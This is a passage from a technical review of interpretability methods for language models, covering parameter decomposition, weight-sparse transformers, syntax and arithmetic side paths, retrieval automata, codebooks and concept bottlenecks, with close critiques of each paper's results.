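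Oldfield and colleagues trained substitutes for layers of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, using 480 million tokens of web text. The Mixture of Decoders had a lower loss than transcoders of the same size at every sparsity level they tried, and its loss barely changed between levels. Its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The main results plot loss against the number of active units and don't give a single figure for the share of the gap closed, so they can't be compared directly with the 30–55% for LoRA adapters. The tests also seem to replace one layer at a time, so they don't show how errors build up across layers.

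The experts' activations were about as good as transcoder features at predicting known categories, such as the topic of a news story, and at steering the model's text. But the accuracy comes partly from keeping a dense computation that the experts don't explain. The model computes all the neurons in z for every token, and D combines them as an ordinary layer would. Oldfield and colleagues found that one expert usually becomes active on all inputs and performs a common base transformation, while the others specialise. The sparse part may therefore describe adjustments to the layer's computation and leave much of that computation unexplained. Versions trained without the shared expert were slightly less accurate but would be a better starting point for a full explanation.

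### Whether the repaired model is still the same model

LoRA repair changes the model, which is a good reason not to use it when studying why the original Gemma gave a particular answer. Adapters placed before the autoencoder can even change which features are active.

Chen and colleagues accept that this rules out their method for some purposes. They reply that splicing in an autoencoder already changes the model, and that the adapters bring its predictions closer to the original's. They also compared internal activations over 500,000 tokens. Activations after the autoencoder were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them, so there was no sign that the adapters had made the model compute its predictions in a different way.

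This is a good argument for the repaired splice over the unrepaired one. It is less convincing against the local replacement model, which keeps the original activations and marks the part that its features don't explain. Models with similar activations can also compute them differently, and Chen and colleagues haven't yet shown that their method finds more accurate circuits.

Karvonen avoids the objection by changing only the autoencoder, but a weaker form of it still applies. An autoencoder trained on the model's final output can learn features that lead to the right prediction through computations the model doesn't normally use. Training on KL alone made the reconstructions worse, so he kept the squared error. Autoencoders trained on both objectives from the start reached similar losses to his fine-tuned ones, but scored lower on several tests in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders.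 Karvonen suggests that their features may be less faithful, or that they might be closer to what the model uses and score lower only because the benchmarks favour features that are easy to interpret.

The objection doesn't apply if people use the adapted model itself, since that is then the model they need to explain. Chen and colleagues partly present the adapted model and its autoencoder this way, as a combined system. Users would then be directly affected by the lost performance. With Gemma-2-9B, they would give up 4.3 points on MMLU to have one layer pass through readable features.

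### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights and leaves its activations as they are. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part has a vector V_c, which determines what the part responds to, and a vector U_c, which determines what it outputs. If V_c is (1, 0) and U_c is (0.5, 2), the part multiplies the first entry of its input by (0.5, 2) and ignores the second. The parts and the remainder add up to exactly the original weights, so the decomposition doesn't need a repaired model or a new kind of layer.

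Choosing the parts is difficult because a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a split in which each token needs as few parts as possible. A second network estimates how important each part is for the current token, from 0 to 1. Removing all or some of a part with importance 0 should not change the model's predictions.

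Removing any combination of unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both count as important. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to change the output the most. Bushnaq and colleagues call the method adversarial parameter decomposition.

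*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested an earlier version of the method, which used only random combinations, on toy networks whose correct parts were known. One network had 5 features in 2 dimensions and another had 40 in 10. The method recovered these parts almost perfectly. The correct parts of a language model aren't known, so results there can't be checked in the same way.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The table shows the loss with the remainder Δ removed. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

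| Parts kept for each token | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When the model runs with only the parts marked as important, its loss is 0.23 nats higher than the original's, which raises perplexity by 26%. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the compute share is similar to the 10% for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 figure came from replacing a single layer and theirs covers nearly the whole network. The two models differ too much in size and training for a close comparison.

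The parts marked as unimportant are not always safe to remove. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination to remove, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. Even so, the central requirement holds only against fairly weak searches.

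They also compared the decomposition with transcoders that replaced all four feed-forward layers. With the same number of active units, the decomposition increased the loss less. But they had trained the decomposition on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although it degraded less when the test differed from the training objective.

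The decomposition's advantage is clearer when researchers allow more parts. Transcoders tend to use almost all the features they are given, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to the decomposition from half to four times that of their main experiment, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000.

Parameter decomposition also works on attention, which the attribution graphs from transcoders leave fixed. Many attention heads in the model attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights, each spread over several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. A retrofit that replaced the heads one by one would split this mechanism up.

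### Sparse weights and bridges to dense models

Another option is to train a model from the start to have weights that are easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually increased the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

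The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the task loss low, replacing removed activations with their averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

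Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, including in dense models of similar ability.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), used an automated method to search for a readable rule for each weight. In sparse models, it found one for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

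These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the largest models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Bridges are their attempt to apply the method to an existing dense model. They train a new sparse model next to the dense one, with a pair of translators before each attention and feed-forward layer. One translator converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixed models, which switch from one network to the other partway through, for making predictions close to those of the original dense model.

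Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. In its sparse partner, they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They changed the channel's value from double to single and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that signaled whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

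The tests show that a readable variable in one network can control the matching behaviour in the other. They don't show that the dense model computes that variable the same way, because the method trains the two networks to match at each bridge but doesn't constrain the steps between them. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Since a sparse partner for all of a large model's behaviour would take too much compute, they suggest training one on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusing requests.

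## Parse trees and symbolic arithmetic attached to an existing model

Researchers have attached parse trees and the rules of arithmetic to trained language models as side paths, extra components that add their results to the hidden state. Both are readable from the start, whereas the sparse network that OpenAI researchers bridged to a dense model had to learn its readable structure. The original weights stay in place, so anyone running the model can remove the side paths.

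### From a parsed sentence to phrase vectors

BLiMP is a grammar test of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weights model, gets 78.58% right. Its hidden states probably contain a good deal of syntax, but as with the structural probes, that doesn't mean the model uses it. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, therefore supply the syntax from outside the model.

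The Berkeley Neural Parser, an existing program, divides each sentence into nested phrases that form a constituency tree. In "the old dog chased cats", the noun phrase "the old dog" and the verb phrase "chased cats" together make up the sentence. The parser runs in advance, and the system stores the trees.

To turn a phrase into a vector, the system averages the embeddings of its tokens, multiplies the average by a matrix specific to the phrase's height in the tree, and normalises the result. Averaging ignores word order, so information about order has to come from the smaller phrases and the model.

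The tokens read these phrase vectors by cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention except that the keys and values come from the phrases. Low layers of the model read small phrases, and higher layers read larger ones. A gate then scales the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the token's hidden state. With a single head, and leaving out the output matrix, the update is

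h_new = h + 0.15 · m · g · a

where a is what the token reads from the phrases, g is the gate and m is a mask. If h is (2, 1), a is (1, −2), g is 0.6 and m is 1, the change is (0.09, −0.18) and the new hidden state is (2.09, 0.82). The mask is 0 for the answer options in a multiple-choice question, so the tree doesn't change their hidden states directly.

Another mask hides every phrase that ends after the current token, because a language model must not see the words it is about to predict. This may not hide enough, because the parser has read the whole sentence and later words can affect how it groups earlier ones. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", the tree for the first six words depends on "fell", which shows that "raced past the barn" describes the horse. BLiMP scores the probability of whole sentences, so this information about later words could raise the score. Testing with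 a parser that reads from left to right would show how much of the gain depends on it.

### Three stages of training

Gao and colleagues, who are mostly at Zhejiang University, train the system in three stages:

1. With the tree branch switched off, they train LoRA adapters on the original model. The adapters learn the format of multiple-choice questions.
2. They freeze the adapters and train only the branch, which includes the phrase matrices, the cross-attention and the gates. The weight of the branch rises from 0 to 0.15 over the first tenth of this stage.
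3. They train the branch and the adapters together.

The model's original weights stay frozen. The training questions come from MMLU and CLOTH, a collection of fill-in-the-blank English tests written by teachers. The table shows the results for Qwen, averaged over five runs. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable, and the score is the correlation between the model's judgments and the correct labels, multiplied by 100. The other scores are percentages.

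| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | BLiMP | CoLA | MMLU | CLOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.58 | 59.71 | 69.98 | 74.60 |
| Adapters only | 80.87 | 53.31 | 70.12 | 83.71 |
| Tree branch, after stage 2 | 83.50 | 54.13 | 68.07 | 83.70 |
| Tree branch, after stage 3 | 83.12 | 56.59 | 71.02 | 83.98 |
| Tree branch, trained in one stage | 80.27 | 52.75 | 69.55 | 84.80 |
| Tree branch without gates | 81.68 | 55.04 | 69.80 | 82.84 |

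The BLiMP score rose by 4.5 points, but the adapters alone account for half of that. On CoLA, the adapters lowered the score by 6.4 points and the tree branch recovered about half of the loss, so the finished model is still 3.1 points worse than the original at judging sentences. Results on the two grammar tests may differ because CoLA requires the model to answer a question posed in words, and a model can assign a higher probability to the correct sentence while being worse at answering a question about it.

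Stage 2 gave the highest BLiMP score but lowered the MMLU score by 2 points, which stage 3 restored. Training everything in one stage gave a slightly lower BLiMP score than adapters alone, so the order of training matters.

The results for Llama-3-8B are stronger evidence that the trees help. Its BLiMP score rose from 79.95 to 84.61, and adapters alone accounted for less than a point of that gain. CoLA rose from 53.57 to 56.69, and MMLU from 54.14 to 54.97. CLOTH rose from 41.79 to 82.74, but adapters alone reached 81.38, so most of that gain comes from training on the question format.

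The comparison with adapters has two weaknesses. First, on Qwen, the adapters have about 10 million trainable weights and the full method has 1.55 billion, about a fifth as many as the model has, so some of the benefit may come from the extra capacity. Second, the researchers describe the adapters-only model as a separate run with the full number of training steps, but its scores on these four tests match those of their stage 1 checkpoint to within 0.01. If the two are the same model, the control had less training than the full method.

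### Bad trees

To check that the benefit comes from grammar, Gao and colleagues replaced the trees with worse ones. Some came from a weak parser, the smallest version of the same program. Others were random or permuted trees, made by corrupting copies of the good ones.

| Trees given to Qwen | BLiMP | CoLA | MMLU | CLOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the strong parser | 83.12 | 56.59 | 71.02 | 83.98 |
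| From the weak parser | 78.25 | 54.21 | 67.33 | 80.66 |
| Random | 74.36 | 50.36 | 64.58 | 70.52 |
| Permuted | 60.55 | 52.66 | 65.55 | 52.57 |

The content of the trees therefore matters a lot. With random or permuted trees, the model does worse than the original on all four tests. Even with the weak parser's trees, it shows no gain on BLiMP and scores 2.7 points lower than the original on MMLU.

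These results also count against the researchers' claim that the gates protect the model by making it ignore the tree when a gate is near zero. If the researchers trained the branch on random trees, the gates should have learned to close, and the scores should have stayed close to those for adapters alone. If they changed the trees only at test time, the gates failed to block the bad ones. The protection didn't work in either case. Removing the gates from the normal system lowered scores by 1.4 points on BLiMP and 1.2 on MMLU, so they do help when the trees are good.

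A better test of capacity would give the branch the same number of weights and a harmless input, such as fixed groups of three words. Random trees don't work for this because they hurt performance themselves.

### Whether the model kept its other abilities

Gao and colleagues say that their method improves grammar without compromising question answering or common-sense reasoning. The MMLU and CLOTH scores are weak evidence for this, because the training data included nearly 100,000 MMLU questions and 77,000 CLOTH questions. The test questions were separate, but training a model on one kind of exam can improve its performance on that kind while weakening its other skills.

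HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two common-sense tests, were not in the training data. Qwen's score rose from 61.79 to 63.23 on HellaSwag and from 73.01 to 74.95 on WinoGrande, and Llama also improved on both. These gains are better evidence, although adapters alone did about as well on Qwen, and both tests are again multiple choice.

The researchers also report that the original weights changed by exactly 0.0, which was guaranteed because they froze those weights. The adapters can still make the model worse. For example, Qwen scored lower on CoLA with adapters alone.

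The trees seem to make the answers more stable. On 1,000 CLOTH questions that were reworded, for example from active to passive, the model with trees gave the same answer as before 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the original model and 91.1% for the model with adapters alone. The remaining BLiMP errors are concentrated in sentences where a question word belongs to a distant gap, as in "Who wouldn't Mitchell investigate he is kissing?" (which BLiMP counts as grammatical).

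Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended writing, conversation or long documents. Writing may be the hardest of these for the method because there is no finished sentence to parse. The parser would have to work on fragments and revise its tree as new words appeared. The weak parser's mistakes hurt performance so much that errors from parsing fragments could easily cancel the gain.

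### Numbers as combinations of vectors

A calculator seems easier to attach, since arithmetic has exact rules and agreed answers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) attached one to the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*. Their system decodes the problem from the hidden state, solves it with ordinary Python code and writes the answer back.

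The decoded problem takes the form of a vector symbolic algebra, a way of building one fixed-length vector out of many named parts. It has the same purpose as the tensor products that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS, but the vectors don't grow. A tensor product of two vectors with 2,048 entries has more than 4 million entries. Dhanraj and Eliasmith instead bind vectors by circular convolution, written ⊛, which returns another 2,048:

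(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎, where the index i − j wraps around at the end of the vector

Suppose the vector for the digit 4 is (1, 2, 0) and the vector for the role "tens" is (0, 1, 0). Binding them rotates the digit by one place, to (0, 1, 2). The inverse of the role keeps its first entry and reverses the order of the rest, which gives (0, 0, 1). Binding (0, 1, 2) with this inverse recovers the digit, (1, 2, 0).

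The vectors in the real system are random, so binding scrambles a digit instead of rotating it. A number is the sum of its bound digits, and 842 becomes

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

Unbinding "tens" from this sum returns the vector for 4 plus noise from the other two terms. The system compares the noisy result with the vectors for all ten digits and takes the closest. Random vectors with 2,048 entries are almost at right angles to one another, so the noise rarely causes a mistake.

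### One problem through the side path

Suppose the prompt asks "What is 910 mod 213?", the remainder when 910 is divided by 213. Llama processes the prompt as usual until layer 17 of 32. The side path then takes the hidden state of the last token, which has 4,096 entries, and multiplies it by an encoder matrix. The encoder's training target for this prompt is

n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 2 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 3) + type ⊛ modulo

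where n₁ and n₂ mark the first and second number.

The system first unbinds the type and compares the result with the eight operations it was trained on. For a similar question, 920 mod 895, the similarity was 1.03 for modulo and below 0.07 for every other operation. The side path continues only if the highest similarity is above 0.8. The system then unbinds the six digits, and a Python function divides 910 by 213 and returns the remainder, 58.

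The system encodes 58 as a new vector, and a decoder matrix turns it into a hidden state with 4,096 entries. The new state of the last token is the average of the decoder's output and the original:

h_new = 0.5 · h + 0.5 · h_decoded

Layers 18 to 32 run as before and should give the highest probability to the token "58". Llama 3 encodes every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so the model can produce the answer in one prediction.

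Llama's own weights stay frozen. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the encoder on problems with known digits and the decoder to turn symbolic vectors back into hidden states. But Llama's later layers normally receive a hidden state that describes the problem, while the side path gives them the solution. They therefore trained the decoder again, this time to raise the probability of the right answer. During this second training, the decoder could simply learn which change to the hidden state makes Llama output a given number.

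The encoder misread about 0.5% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens and 0.6% of hundreds. If these errors are independent, roughly 4% of problems contain at least one misread digit. One matrix can therefore extract nearly all the information from one token, at least when every question has the same wording.

### Fifteen times more problems solved

Dhanraj and Eliasmith tested the system on 2,000 problems with numbers of up to three digits. For multiplication and least common multiple problems, the answer is the last three digits of the result. They compared the system with the original Llama, with Llama prompted to explain its reasoning step by step, and with a LoRA adapter trained on the same problems.

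| Problem | Original | Step by step | LoRA | Side path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% | 98.7% |
| Multiplication | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.5% | 95.6% |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6% | 93.2% | 74.5% | 94.2% |
| Least common multiple | 2.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% | 87.3% |
| Square, then modulo | 7.0% | 32.7% | 5.5% | 58.9% |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 91.2% |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 99.4% |
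| Bitwise OR | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% | 97.6% |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0% | 78.8% | 46.5% | 98.2% |
| Integer division (not in training) | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 97.4% |

The paper's headline result is that the side path solves 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step reasoning and LoRA, with 88.6% lower loss. The first figure is misleading because Dhanraj and Eliasmith calculated the ratio of scores for each of the eight trained problem types and then averaged the ratios. XOR alone has a ratio of 90 against step-by-step reasoning, which scored only 1.1% on it. Averaging the scores first gives 90.4% for the side path, 30.8% for step-by-step reasoning and 20.7% for LoRA. The side path still improves greatly on both, scoring about three times as high as step-by-step reasoning and more than four times as high as LoRA.

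The loss figure averages a 91% reduction compared with step-by-step reasoning and an 86% reduction compared with LoRA, but loss isn't a good measure of the step-by-step baseline. On modulo, the measured loss for step-by-step reasoning rose from 2.9 to 4.4 even though accuracy improved from 53.5% to 69.7%.

Neither baseline was very strong. The step-by-step prompt had no worked examples, while the other versions had two. The LoRA adapter had as many weights as the side path but trained for only one pass through the data, whereas the encoder and decoder had 1,000 passes before their final one. More importantly, the side path came with a correct program for multiplication, which LoRA had to learn from examples.

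The obvious comparison is with a Llama that can run code. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes program-aided reasoning, in which a language model translates a problem into Python and an interpreter computes the answer. Each of these ten problems takes about one line of code, so program-aided reasoning would probably have solved them nearly every time without changing the model. Dhanraj and Eliasmith object that such methods use only tokens and ignore the richer information in the hidden state. They didn't test whether that information helps, and it can add little to a problem made of two numbers and an operation.

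The method also worked on Llama 3.2 1B, where average accuracy over the ten problem types rose from 24.3% to 80.5%. The small model scored higher than the large one on squares followed by modulo, 83% to 58.9%. The researchers suggest that this problem is hard for the large model because it takes two steps. But Python does both steps, and the small model faced the same problem, so the cause is more likely how the large model's later layers combine the answer with the original hidden state.

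### Tests on unrelated tasks

The side path should stay off when a question doesn't match any of the eight trained operations. To test this, Dhanraj and Eliasmith left addition and integer division out of the training data. In one division problem, the highest similarity was 0.57, for modulo, so the side path stayed off.

The side path probably didn't stay off for every untrained problem. A frozen model gives the same answers to the same questions if nothing intervenes, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 98.2% on addition and rose from 95.2% to 97.4% on division. Either the side path switched on for some of these problems or the runs used different questions. The researchers chose 0.8 as the threshold because the similarities for trained and untrained problems overlapped least there, which also suggests that the side path occasionally switched on by mistake. The loss on addition is small compared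 with that from LoRA, which is always on and cut accuracy to 46.5%.

The other test used questions unrelated to mathematics. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), there were five prompts on each of seven topics, including "Does morality exist independently of humans?" The similarity stayed below 0.8 for all 35. With so few prompts, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%. Questions about morality are also easy to tell from arithmetic. A tax form, a page of code or a history of the 910s would be more likely to set off the side path by mistake.

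### Reading more than one token

The encoder reads only the last token, so Llama's attention must already have moved information about both numbers and the operation there. Results from Naganna and colleagues suggest that this process varies with the problem's format.

The follow-up, *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (2026), supports that. Dhanraj and Eliasmith varied the wording of the questions, used little training data, and replaced the encoder matrix with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of several tokens. The new encoder averaged 93.1% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for the old one, and handled longer inputs much better. They also ran experiments with four- and six-digit numbers.

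The improvement may make the method less useful for interpretability. In his thesis on the same work, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), Dhanraj reports that the matrix made the fewest mistakes around layers 17 and 19, with about 0.5 wrong digits out of 3. The transformer encoder did best at layers 1 and 2, with 0.05 wrong digits. After one or two layers, a hidden state still contains little more than the token and some context, so an encoder that works best there is mostly extracting the question, much as a program could from the text. Its success doesn't reveal much about how Llama represents a problem in the layers where it would normally solve it.

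### Retrieval along an automaton

A side path can also join the model after its last layer. RetoMaton, which Alon and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs a collection of text through a language model and stores each hidden state along with the token that came next. It links each stored state to the one that follows it in the text and groups similar states into clusters. The clusters and links form a weighted finite automaton, a finite state machine with weighted transitions. During generation, the system finds stored states close to the current one and follows their links until they no longer match the text, then searches again.

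The stored tokens give a second prediction, which the system mixes with the model's own:

P(token) = λ · P_retrieved(token) + (1 − λ) · P_model(token)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.3, the stored text gives it 0.8, and λ is 0.2, the combined probability is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

Mamidala, Chhabra and Mali (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this with a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. A store built from Wikipedia articles did not improve results on any of three tests. Stores built for each test raised GSM8K from 48.75% to 50.49%, TriviaQA exact matches from 39.62% to 41.96%, and MMLU from 23% to 30.54%.

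These gains are hard to attribute to better reasoning. The GSM8K and MMLU stores were built from those tests' training questions, and each TriviaQA question had its own store of evidence documents. The original MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the store may mainly have corrected a bias toward certain answer letters. Mamidala and colleagues report the best of up to 60 combinations of settings for each task, and that selection could easily produce a gain of 1.7 points on GSM8K.

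The store lets a researcher look up the passages that supported each new token. In one trace, the entries behind the answer "Moonwalk" came from a sentence about Michael Jackson's autobiography. These entries account only for the retrieved part of the prediction, which had a weight of at most 0.25. The rest came from Llama as before.

### Why removable paths are safe and explain little

Setting λ to 0 turns a model with RetoMaton back into the original. The arithmetic path switches off for most prompts, and Llama's output is unchanged whenever it is off. Accuracy on unrelated prompts can therefore fall by no more than the share of those prompts on which the path wrongly switches on. If that happened for one prompt in a thousand, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, however bad the path's output was. None of the sparse substitutes for whole layers has a guarantee like this.

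Tree attention has a weaker version of the guarantee. Its gates never close completely, so the branch affects every sentence unless someone disables it. After stage 3, disabling only the branch leaves the adapters that were trained with it in place, and Gao and colleagues did not test that combination. Restoring the original Qwen requires removing the adapters too, which also removes the gain in grammar.

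The same property limits how much side paths help us understand the model. *Attention as Binding* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of system. Hybrid systems treat the transformer as a black box and leave the structure to outside modules, while in the other kind, attention heads or memory take on logical roles. The three side paths are closer to the hybrid systems. All the weights that handled grammar, arithmetic and facts before are still running, and nobody understands them any better.

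Dhanraj and Eliasmith would partly disagree. They argue that a single matrix can only rearrange information already present, so its success shows that Llama keeps the two numbers and the operation separate. This is a finding about the hidden state, but like any probe result, it doesn't show how Llama uses the numbers when the side path is off.

Even when the path is on, its record can be a poor explanation of the answer. For a square followed by modulo, the record lists the digits, the operation and the result of the Python function, yet Llama answered 41% of these problems incorrectly. Unless the encoder misread these problems far more often than average, many of the records contain the correct result even though Llama's answer was wrong. In those cases, the error arose somewhere in layers 18 to 32.

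Replacing all of the hidden state, instead of half, with the decoder's output would force the later layers to rely on the symbolic result. It would also delete any other information the hidden state held about the text, and a calculator's output can't replace it.

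## Codes and named concepts as bottlenecks

A bottleneck forces a model's information through a restricted form, such as a few entries from a fixed list or a set of scores for named concepts, and the rest of the model can use only what gets through. If the model still predicts well, the restricted form must contain most of the information it needs. Side paths explain little because the original computation keeps running beside them. In practice, a lot of information doesn't fit through a bottleneck, so designers usually add a second, less readable channel to carry the rest.

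### Replacing vectors with codes

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks, learned lists of vectors called codes, after the attention heads or feed-forward layers of pretrained transformers. Each codebook replaces a component's output a with the sum of the k most similar codes. The similarity between a and a code c is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) and its codebook contains (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.89, 0.32 and −0.45. With k = 2, the output is replaced by the sum of the two most similar codes, (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). An output of (6, 2) would give the same result, because it points in the same direction. A code is therefore either on or off, unlike a feature in a sparse autoencoder, which also has a strength.

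This is a severe restriction. Choosing eight codes from a list of 10,000 conveys 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers holds 16,384. Each attention head has its own codebook, so a layer with 16 heads can convey about 1,456 bits.

The codes replace what a component adds to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself. In versions with codes only after attention, the feed-forward layers still add unrestricted vectors, so the codes cover only part of the computation.

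### What the codes cost

Tamkin and colleagues write that, with the right settings, coded models have a loss and accuracy "close to or better than the original models". They gave the originals the same fine-tuning, so the two can be compared directly. In their one-layer story model, with 21 million parameters, the version with codes after the feed-forward layer matched the fine-tuned original's loss of 1.57 and had nearly the same accuracy, predicting 59.5% of tokens correctly against 59.3%. The only clear improvements are over the original before fine-tuning.

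The larger model, Pythia-410M, has 24 layers and 410 million parameters. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, every coded version did worse than the ordinary one.

| Version | Active codes per layer | Loss | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 410 million parameters | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 8 codes per attention head | 128 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 64 codes per attention head | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
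| 100 codes per feed-forward layer | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 64 codes for each of 16 feed-forward slices | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| Ordinary model, 160 million parameters | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The coded versions have between 15% and 86% higher perplexity than the ordinary model. The version that the researchers went on to study, with eight codes per head, performs about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The two best versions use 1,024 codes in each layer, as many as there are entries in the hidden state, so replacing the hidden state with codes would do little to help a person understand one token.

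The damage is much greater when the original weights are frozen. In a separate set of runs, the eight-code version predicted 46.2% of tokens correctly after full fine-tuning, but only 31.2% when the researchers froze the original model and trained just the codes. Training all of it from random weights gave 38.5%, so the pretrained weights were useful even though the codes disrupted them. The researchers didn't tune each variant's settings thoroughly, so the gaps may be overstated.

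The codes don't save compute either, because finding the most similar ones takes time. Even with a fast search method, the 410-million-parameter model slowed from 14.8 to 7.2 tokens per second.

### Clear codes in a damaged model

The most readable codes came from a small network, with a hidden state of only 128 entries, trained on an artificial task. A finite state machine moves between 100 numbered states, each with ten permitted successors, and the network predicts the digits of the sequence. With one active code per codebook, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that responded to a particular state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Swapping in the codes for another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to that state's successors.

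But this network was much worse at the task, although its loss had risen by only 0.09 nats, from 1.18 to 1.27. The share of permitted moves in the sequences it generated had fallen from 96.8% to 63.7%. Raising that share to 95.8% took 128 codes per codebook, which removed the sparsity that had made the codes readable.

Codes can also control a language model's topic. In the Wikipedia model, the researchers found codes that seemed to represent football and switched them on throughout generation. The share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they changed one code in each affected codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all the active codes. People had to work out what the codes meant by reading the passages that activated them, which can be tricky. For example, a code for fighting in the story model may respond to "the" just before "quarrel" and not to "quarrel" itself.

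### One sentence through a concept bottleneck

Building a concept bottleneck starts with listing named concepts and labeling training examples with them. A concept predictor then learns to score each concept from the model's hidden state, and the output layer receives only those scores. Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020, with one training loss for the concepts and another for the final answer.

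A pretrained language model turns the review "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind" into a hidden state, from which the predictor calculates three scores. The output layer multiplies each score by a weight to decide whether the review is positive.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about food | 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Praise for staff | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
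| High prices | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability that the review is positive. A reader can see that the complaint about the soup made the prediction negative. Someone who thinks the complaint shouldn't count can set its score to 0, which raises the total to 1.1 and the probability to 75%.

A short list of concepts may cover nearly everything that matters for a classifier. CB-LLM (Sun et al., 2025) uses concepts that ChatGPT proposed for particular datasets of reviews and news stories. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes such lists as high in quality but far too narrow for a general model, which also has to handle code, mathematics and scientific writing.

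The concepts must hold much more information when the model generates text. After "The soup was cold but the waiter was", the model has to score every token in its vocabulary. High scores for the concepts "restaurants" and "praise" would favour "kind" and "friendly", but also "menu" and "delicious". Neither concept indicates that the next word should be an adjective that can describe a person. A list of topics would need many more concepts to cover grammar, spelling and names.

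### Leakage

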